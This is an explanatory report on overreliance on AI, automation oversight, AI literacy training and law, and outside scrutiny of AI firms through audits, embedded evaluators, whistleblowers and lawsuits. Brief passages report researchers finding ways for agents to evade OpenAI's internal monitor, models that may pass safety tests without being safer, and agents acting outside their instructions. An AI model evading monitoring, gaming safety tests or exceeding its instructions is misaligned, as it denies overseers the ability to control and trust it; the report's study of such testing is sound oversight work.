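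People over-rely on AI partly because the model writes just as fluently when it is wrong and tends to agree with whoever is asking. The interface can contribute if it makes accepting an answer easier than questioning it. So can a user's lack of time or expertise, or a general inclination to trust machines. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents. The number involving overreliance rose as AI spread, and these incidents remained a persistent part of the total.

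People can also rely on AI too little. Someone who has seen a system make a mistake may ignore its good advice afterwards. A successful remedy has to help people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones, which is harder than making them suspicious.

### Warnings, sources and time to think

The simplest remedy is a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, Kıyak and colleagues asked medical students to make diagnoses with ChatGPT's advice. Students who saw the standard line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" used the advice no differently from those who did not.

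Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other remedies on 400 people, who answered either logic questions from a law school admission test or questions that required estimating a number. The remedies led participants to follow fewer wrong answers from the AI, but generally did not make them better at judging when to rely on it.

Specific warnings look more promising. In a set of studies with 225 people, Cabrera and colleagues told participants where an AI system tended to fail at tasks such as spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. This helped participants catch the system's errors. The note-taker's supplier could likewise tell doctors that its software confuses fifteen with fifty.

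A developer can also make the model express doubt. Sunnie Kim and her colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in most cases, answers from an AI search engine. When those answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately themselves. The impersonal wording "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Expressions of doubt help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty.

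Sources also help. In a later experiment by Kim's group with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with links. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on one or more links only 22–28% of the time. Kim's group had chosen links to accurate, high-quality pages, so the names of the sources may explain much of the effect. Outside the laboratory, an official-looking link to a bad page might reassure people just as well. Written explanations of an answer were riskier, because they increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

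Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims each. For each claim, the workers had an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that opened with a click in the same window. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. They rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

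A stronger measure makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

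Changing the interface has generally worked better than warning the user, largely because a good interface makes checking easier. After a warning, the doctor still has only a few seconds and nothing to compare the draft with. If the software displayed each dose beside the patient's recorded words, she could check it at a glance. The studies by Cabrera and colleagues suggest that knowledge still matters, and the interface can supply it when the doctor needs it.

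Companies have a commercial reason to avoid designs that annoy customers, so hospitals and other deployers may have to demand such designs when they buy software. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of AI advisers that organisations offer to the public. Most of the experiments were short exercises, so they may not show what happens over long use, when a doctor who has to confirm every dose may start clicking without looking.

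### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

The front of a car crumples in a collision and absorbs much of the force, protecting the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its maker at the operator's expense. The operator is closest to the accident, and it is easy to imagine her having acted differently, while the design decisions behind it were made years earlier by many people.

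On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A television programme was streaming on the employee's phone, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system whenever the car drove itself.

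The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, both of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

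In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Only the operator was prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish's term fits this case only in part. The operator could have braked, she was there to watch the road, and company rules prohibited using a phone. But Uber had assigned one person to spend hours watching for an emergency that almost never came. Psychologists had known for decades that people do this badly. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular jumps of its hand, and within half an hour they began to miss more of them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people with the monitoring, which they do poorly, and with the hardest emergencies, which they have had little recent practice handling.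 Improving the machine can make this worse, since an operator who rarely sees an error has less reason to stay alert.

The problem extends beyond vehicles. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. Even willing users can fail to benefit from a good system. Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. The models are now old, but the gap came largely from how people and models exchanged information, so a better model would not necessarily close it.

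Kroll and colleagues advise assuming, in general, that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Investigators can start from that assumption and still find fault with an operator who was watching television. But they should not stop at the operator's fault, as car makers did when they blamed crashes on drivers.

### What users can reasonably owe

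Asking users to check everything would cost more than it is worth. The sensible amount of checking depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that an output contains a particular kind of error, the chance *d* that a check would reveal it, the loss *L* if it went unnoticed, and the cost *c* of the check. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A user's duty to check AI output should grow with the harm an error could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI-written medical note in 200 contains a wrong dose, and that reading the dose back to the patient takes half a minute and reveals 80% of these errors. The doctor then catches a wrong dose in 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4% of notes, or one in 250, so each catch takes about two hours of reading back. Two hours is little time to spend preventing a dangerous dose, but far too much to spend preventing a spelling mistake in an internal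 email.

By the same calculation, users cannot be expected to detect hidden defects. If *d* is close to zero, checking is almost useless, however large the possible loss. Discovering the bias in the US health model, for example, required comparing scores and illnesses across thousands of patients, which the developer or a large health provider could do but a nurse could not. Suppliers can raise *d* by making errors easier to see, and lower *c* by making checks quicker. Either change increases what it is fair to ask of a doctor.

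Courts have drawn a similar distinction in cases that Blanchard and colleagues describe. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. The customer had no reason to think that one part of the site was less reliable than another. By contrast, courts in several countries have punished lawyers who filed documents citing cases that AI had invented. Lawyers have the training and the legal databases to look up a case, and clients pay them to be careful.

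Users should also be fairly open about using AI, mainly with people who would act differently if they knew. A doctor should tell a colleague who is about to rely on a note that AI drafted it, because the colleague may then check the dose more carefully. A label on every document that AI helped produce would soon become as easy to ignore as a general warning. Employers also have to let staff disclose their use of AI safely, because staff who expect to be punished for it will go on hiding it.

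Reporting faults is a modest duty if there is an easy way to do it. The doctor who quietly corrected the mistaken fifty would only have needed to send the supplier a short message. The people who design incident reporting have to decide where such reports should go and who should act on them.

The duty not to misuse AI, for example by using it to defraud someone or make a weapon, is the simplest because it requires no technical skill. It is also the least useful safeguard, since the people it is aimed at have already decided to ignore it. Developers therefore cannot rely on terms of use to prevent deliberate harm.

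Such limited duties do not excuse a doctor who signs a note without reading it, despite having the time and knowing that the software confuses doses. That is recklessness, which even a just culture punishes. But a clinic that allows ten seconds per note has made proper checking impossible, and it should answer for the errors its doctors miss.

AI agents will make the duty to check harder to meet. TC260's 2026 framework describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a user who has to read them all will save no time by using it. She can still decide in advance what the agent may do, for instance by letting it prepare payments but not send them. To do this, she needs the developer to offer the setting, explain it clearly and make the agent stop for approval before it does anything irreversible.

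## What can schools, universities and workplace training achieve?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI sensibly and judge its output and risks. Schools teach it to people who will encounter AI in everyday life, employers teach it to staff who operate particular systems, and universities also train the engineers who will build those systems. A pupil should learn that a fluent answer can be wrong. A doctor whose clinic uses an AI note-taker should know if it confuses "fifteen" with "fifty", and the engineers who build it should know how to find such a fault before it affects a patient. Few researchers have tested whether this teaching changes what people do, and the trials with more encouraging results tested short, specific training.

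### Lessons for everyone

The European Commission and the OECD have written an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Their May 2025 draft lists 22 competences in four areas. Pupils learn to engage with AI (noticing when a system uses it and deciding whether to accept its output), create with it, manage it (choosing which tasks to hand over) and understand how people design it. Each country decides what to teach and when, since the framework is not a curriculum. The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA survey, using simulated online tasks, which should reveal more than asking them to rate their own understanding of AI.

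China has gone further in making AI lessons compulsory. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give pupils at least eight hours of them a year, either as a separate subject or within others such as science. Under national guidance from the same year, young children try out AI tools, while older pupils learn how the tools work and then build simple applications. The guidance also bars primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own. A child who gets only Beijing's minimum will spend 96 hours on AI over twelve years of school, but the number of hours does not show whether pupils have become better judges of AI.

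*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, open to students of any subject. Each weekly class lasts 2 hours and 40 minutes, and students spend about 75 minutes of it on practical work with AI tools. They first use AI to help them understand single papers, then sort a collection of papers into themes, look for gaps in the research and write a full review. Students must be able to explain and defend every claim they submit, however much AI contributed to it.

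The course also teaches students to vary how much they check AI output. They verify every reference that a general chatbot supplies from memory, because chatbots have often invented references. When a tool extracts facts from a paper it has open, they check a sample of about a quarter of those facts. This applies the rule that checking should depend on how likely an error is and how much harm it could do.

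In surveys before and after the course, students' confidence that they could spot information AI had made up rose by 1.45 standard deviations, and their confidence in crediting AI's contributions rose by 2.40 standard deviations. These gains are very large, but the surveys measured confidence rather than ability. The students had also chosen to take the course, and there was no comparison group.

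Lessons cannot be the main protection for children, who cannot be expected to catch what moderation systems miss. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviews 100 studies of young people and AI. Some described children asking AI for complete answers before attempting a task, and quieter pupils asking their teachers even fewer questions once AI was in the classroom. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed remedies. They had built few and evaluated fewer, often measuring how well the software worked rather than whether it protected anyone. Saha and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which the best automatic moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and AI.

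### Article 4 and the duty to train staff

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains one general duty to teach people about AI. This duty, in Article 4, covers every provider and deployer, including a small firm whose staff use a chatbot. From February 2025, it required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The Act did not define "sufficient". *AI Literacy*, the European Commission's question-and-answer guidance, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

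In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the duty. The Commission and member states would merely have encouraged companies to train their staff, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm William Fry. The Commission argued that a single rule was ineffective because it did not suit such varied organisations, and that it burdened smaller firms. It offered no impact assessment because it considered its amendments to the Act technical. No one had yet enforced the duty, which national authorities were due to start supervising only in August 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The Commission therefore had hardly any evidence about the rule's effects, though it had complaints about the cost.

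The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, recommending that companies keep the duty and that any new task for governments "complement, not replace" it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The European Parliament also resisted, voting 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that kept a duty to help staff improve their AI literacy (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The final law follows Parliament's wording almost exactly, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

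| Version of Article 4 | What providers and deployers must do | What governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure sufficient staff literacy, as far as they can | Nothing under this article |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing | Encourage companies to ensure sufficient literacy |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of staff literacy | Support companies' efforts, partly with practical examples |

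The new text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old wording, "to their best extent", didn't require a result either. Still, an inspector could previously ask whether the clinic's doctors knew enough to use the note-taker safely, but can now ask only whether the clinic did something suitable to help them learn, which the clinic can more easily show with an attendance list. The law still requires companies to consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect, so a clinic that showed its doctors only a general video on the history of AI would have a weak answer.

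Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, says that to meet the duty, a deployer should give its staff a general understanding of AI, consider its own role and the risks of the particular system, and keep the training up to date. The deployer does not need an external certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. The regulator also recommends keeping records, since a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed.

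For the clinic, a sensible programme would have four parts:

- The manager lists everyone who works with the note-taker, including temporary doctors and contractors, and what each person already knows.
- All of them learn the basics, such as why the software can write a wrong dose in a confident sentence.
- Those who sign notes practise on the clinic's own examples of errors, and learn when to turn the tool off and whom to tell.
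- The manager records who attended and what they covered, checks whether it worked, and repeats the training when the supplier changes the software.

Free courses can cover the second part. The German learning platform AI Campus offers an introduction to AI and another course on the Act itself (*EU AI Act*, 2026). Neither course can cover the fact that this software mishears "fifteen", which a doctor has to learn from the supplier or from the clinic's own list of mistakes.

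The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that deployers of systems the Act classes as high-risk face more specific requirements. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though after the recent postponement this will not apply before December 2027. Authority is important because a well-trained doctor who is not allowed to turn the tool off can make little use of her training.

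### Teaching the people who will build AI

Computing degrees usually include some ethics. ABET, an American accreditor of degree programmes, expects computing graduates to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles, and the international curriculum guidelines of 2023 include a section on society, ethics and the profession. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme has philosophers teach sessions inside ordinary computing courses. Students on a machine learning course, for example, might discuss discrimination while learning to build models that could lead to it. The aim is for students to see such questions as part of design work, which a separate ethics course in the final year might not achieve.

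Ethics teaching does not necessarily cover safety engineering. The developers of the US health model that underestimated Black patients' needs already cared about bias, but they looked for it in the wrong place. Practice in tracing how each measurement is produced and what could distort it might have helped them more than ethics teaching.

Some courses teach the safety of advanced AI. ARENA, a programme in London, spends several weeks teaching people with programming experience to examine the inner workings of language models and test them for dangerous abilities. It prepares a small number of volunteers for specialist jobs. An engineer who builds medical software on someone else's model would need a different course, with more on testing in real workplaces and handling users' complaints.

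Telling engineers what their profession expects seems to achieve little. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave eleven short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a leading computing society, made no detectable difference to their choices. Reading a code once is a much weaker intervention than taking a course, so the result does not show that Harvard's approach fails. But it is a reason to distrust any company that offers a signed code as proof of its engineers' judgement.

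Even good safety teaching can fail if workplaces don't let graduates act on what they learned. The engineers who warned against the Challenger launch knew the danger but could not stop the launch. Universities can teach engineers to recognise a hazard, but employers and lawmakers decide whether those engineers can safely report it.

### Does training change what people do?

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that measured behaviour as well as knowledge. They recruited American adults online and analysed results from 274 of them. Roughly half spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and then chose the responses that human raters would prefer. During the exercise, they also saw how a model can pick up stereotypes or learn to use emotional appeals. The control group watched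 an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

Everyone then rated their own AI literacy on ten questions. The role-players averaged 55.2 out of 70 and the control group 51.4, a moderate difference of just under 0.6 standard deviations. Next, each participant dealt with one AI agent, which asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower among the role-players. If an agent would normally persuade half of a group, that reduction would lower its success rate to about 37%.

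The reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%, and the result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.045). No real money changed hands, although Fan and colleagues told participants to act as if it would. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a more persuasive model might overcome the same training.

However, people with higher literacy scores were no better at resisting persuasion, and the rise in scores did not explain the training's effect. The exercise seems to have helped in a way the questionnaire did not measure. An employer who used the same questionnaire to judge a course could therefore keep a useless one or drop a good one. The training also made people less likely to agree to the charity's request and the hotel recommendation, which were legitimate. Among those who did agree to pay,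 the role-players gave more to the charity than the control group did (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no stated purpose ($43.18 against $60.82). This may reflect finer judgement, but the averages come from small groups.

General suspicion is a poor goal for training, as an invented test for the clinic shows. A doctor reads 20 AI-written notes, five of which contain a wrong dose. Before training, she spots two of the five errors and wrongly queries one of the 15 good notes. Afterwards, she spots four errors but queries six good notes. She catches twice as many errors but judges only 13 notes correctly, down from 16. The clinic may accept the extra queries for dangerous drugs. For routine letters, they would waste her time, and she would probably soon stop checking.

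Few AI literacy scales resemble such a test. Most ask people to agree or disagree with statements about themselves, such as "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", so a confident person who cannot detect them will score well. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) cites a review of 16 validated scales, which found that researchers had checked only a minority for whether they register real change over time, and none for measurement error or for whether they work equally well across cultures. A government that used these scales to compare countries, or to show that its lessons had worked, would have weak evidence.

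Practice with failures looks more promising than instruction. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnosis, but still not all of it. The experiment was small and predates modern AI, but it measured what people looked at. The training would also be easy to copy. A clinic, for example, could put known errors into practice notes. However, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that the tendency to follow faulty automated advice affects experts as well as beginners, and that training does not prevent it.

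Nobody knows how long the effect of the role-playing exercise lasts, since participants met the persuasive agent almost immediately afterwards. The closest evidence comes from a game that teaches players to recognise the tricks of fake news by having them produce it. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2021) found that the game's effect lasted at least three months when researchers retested players regularly, but faded substantially within about two months when they didn't. If the effects of AI training fade similarly, a yearly course would leave staff with little protection for most of the year, and a five-minute exercise each month might serve them better.

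### Confidence, use and lessons that go out of date

A person who learns more about AI may also use it more. The Melbourne survey found more careless use among employees with AI training, although heavy users may simply be more likely to get trained. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems using ChatGPT. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points on average, and those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

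Hossain's study of 382 undergraduates at one American university separates how much students rely on AI from how they do it. Hossain sorted them into four types by their answers to a questionnaire:

| Type | How the student uses AI for writing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Deliberately, checking what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | For limited tasks such as rephrasing | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | As a partner for developing ideas | 30.4% |
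| Dependent | To do the work, with little checking | 4.5% |

In Hossain's survey, the odds of a student being dependent on AI rather than strategic in using it were about 89% lower for each extra point of AI literacy on a seven-point scale. But literacy did not predict how heavily students relied on AI once the analysis accounted for their experience with it and their belief in its usefulness, both of which were linked to heavier reliance. The dependent group had only 17 students, and the answers were self-reported and collected at one point in time. Careful students may also be more likely to learn about AI, so teaching AI literacy may reduce dependence less than the 89% figure suggests.

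Understanding AI and being used to it may even have opposite effects on how readily people use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who understand AI less are more open to using it, partly because it seems magical to them. A course that explains how models work could therefore reduce misplaced awe, while a course spent mostly on writing prompts could lead people to use AI more without checking its output any better.

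Training can lower the rate of uncaught errors and still leave more errors in total if staff use AI more. The number of uncaught errors equals the number of uses multiplied by the rate. If training cuts the rate by 30% but staff then use AI 50% more, the total becomes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was, a rise of 5%. The clinic may still be better off, because some of the new uses will replace work in which people would have made mistakes themselves. To find out, it has to count errors as well as attendance.

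The setting in which people use AI often affects their behaviour more than what they were taught. Of the 14 students Hossain interviewed, 11 named their instructor's policy as the main influence on whether they used AI in a course. All 14 had come across references that AI had invented, and students had mostly learned to check by trial and error, with little formal teaching. A clear rule from a teacher or manager, like software that makes checking easy, influences people while they are using AI, when they may not be thinking about a lesson from months earlier.

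Lessons about AI's weaknesses also go out of date quickly. Gogovi tells students that chatbots get 30–50% of bibliographic details wrong, a figure from studies of earlier models. Someone who learned this and then found a newer model reliable might stop checking altogether, even though the remaining errors would be harder to spot. Gogovi addresses this by having students compare five tools and learn habits that apply to all of them, such as tracing a claim to its source. This approach suits schools because a child who started school in Beijing in 2025 will leave in about 2037, long after any list of current faults has stopped being useful.

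Staff need to learn both the habits and the tool's current faults. The note-taker's supplier could send the clinic a few examples of new errors with each update, and the doctors could practise on them that week.

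## What do civil society groups, journalists, workers and courts add?

A trained doctor or engineer may notice a fault in an AI system without having the power to correct it. Researchers, reporters, unions and people who bring lawsuits can put pressure on the company responsible, and companies have changed products and policies as a result. But because these outsiders do not run the systems they criticise, their influence depends on getting information that AI companies mostly control.

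### Audits from outside

Anyone who can use a product can test it. In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of members of parliament through face-analysis software from three companies. The software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They published the results and named the companies.

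Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later. At the three named companies, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The comparison suggests that public naming helped reduce errors, though the companies may have differed in other ways.

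The researchers needed no permission for this audit, but they could test only what the companies sold. An outsider cannot examine an unreleased model this way or see how a developer trained it. Even testing a public chatbot for dangerous behaviour can break the developer's terms of use. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and others asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who did such testing in good faith.

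### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see that information and tell the public what they concluded from it.

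In October, Anthropic gave this access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three of the five arrangements have fairly detailed public terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
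| Access | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may redact | Material in predefined categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
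| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are more generous on paper, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company itself decides what falls within the categories. These include customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits publicly as essential. The pilot's six staff will spend four months at OpenAI, but they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

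Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the restrictions. The pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and the access is not "employee-like". Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see the full report.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of Altman's pledge.

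After the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, twelve of the organisations and researchers who attended signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted research that informs AI policy to have "unambiguous independence from industry influence", and evaluators to get access "on terms that are established by regulators and researchers". Neither company's arrangement meets that demand, because the companies chose the assessors, negotiated the terms and can decline to renew them.

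### What the first assessments achieved

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

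Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a broader right than it had described in October. METR's work had begun in August, so older terms may have applied. Redaction on this scale can be avoided. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which discloses no important redactions beyond those it notes.

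METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has done so. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

An outside test also exposed a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that watches the company's internal AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. METR reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

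Critics still doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of the employees under the rules for financial auditors. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it does not simply repeat what the company wants, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. METR's employees and their friends at AI companies may also share assumptions, as the industry, regulator and public did in Japan before Fukushima.

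Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent evaluator would lack agreed standards like those auditors normally use to check a company's accounts. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on safety tests without becoming safer. If evaluators' conclusions rest largely on judgement, other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it, which redaction prevents.

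### Employees who speak out

Employees may have important documents that a company has not agreed to show evaluators. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Within days, OpenAI said it would drop the terms. The disclosure required both former employees willing to share their documents and a journalist to publish the story.

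California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August.

| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
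| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or of other EU law that the directive covers |
| Whom they may tell | Managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Their employer or the authorities |
| Going public | Not protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to act |

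SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let staff report anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on their reports. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Both laws leave gaps. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not protect an engineer at the note-taker's supplier who reported that the software confused fifteen with fifty, because the supplier is probably not a frontier developer and the fault would harm patients one at a time. California's general whistleblower law might help the engineer if the fault broke the law. The EU directive covers more people but is limited to reports of breaches of law, so it offers less to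 an employee who sees a danger that no rule covers, as at Chernobyl. European law also cannot easily protect an engineer in San Francisco from being fired.

Employees can also act together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They revealed no secrets, so whistleblower law was mostly irrelevant. Their protection came mostly from their numbers, because a company would harm itself by punishing hundreds of its own engineers.

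Amodei's September essay used nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of other leading companies supported its call. The letter may have made it easier for them to say so. But from late August, journalists and companies were also disclosing, every week or two, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions, so nobody can tell how much the letter contributed. Because the signatories chose to sign, we can't infer from their number what most AI employees believe. Many signatories hold shares in the companies they want to slow down, which makes their appeal more striking but also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with their employers.

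### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A court can order a company to hand over documents that it would not willingly show an evaluator. American lawsuits made the tobacco industry's internal files public this way. A court can also award compensation, which gives other companies a financial reason to be careful. But lawsuits usually begin after someone has been harmed, take years, and often end in a private settlement that leaves the main question undecided.

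On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to tell the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered contacting the police but had seen no credible and imminent plan. After the ban, the attacker opened a second account.

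In March, the mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old sued OpenAI in British Columbia. Other families filed suits in California in April. They allege that OpenAI knew the user was dangerous, that its leaders rejected safety staff's advice to alert the police, and that its ban was too easy to evade. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the user and decided not to alert the police, and Altman has apologised to the town. The apology does not establish legal liability, and no plaintiff has yet proved these allegations at trial.

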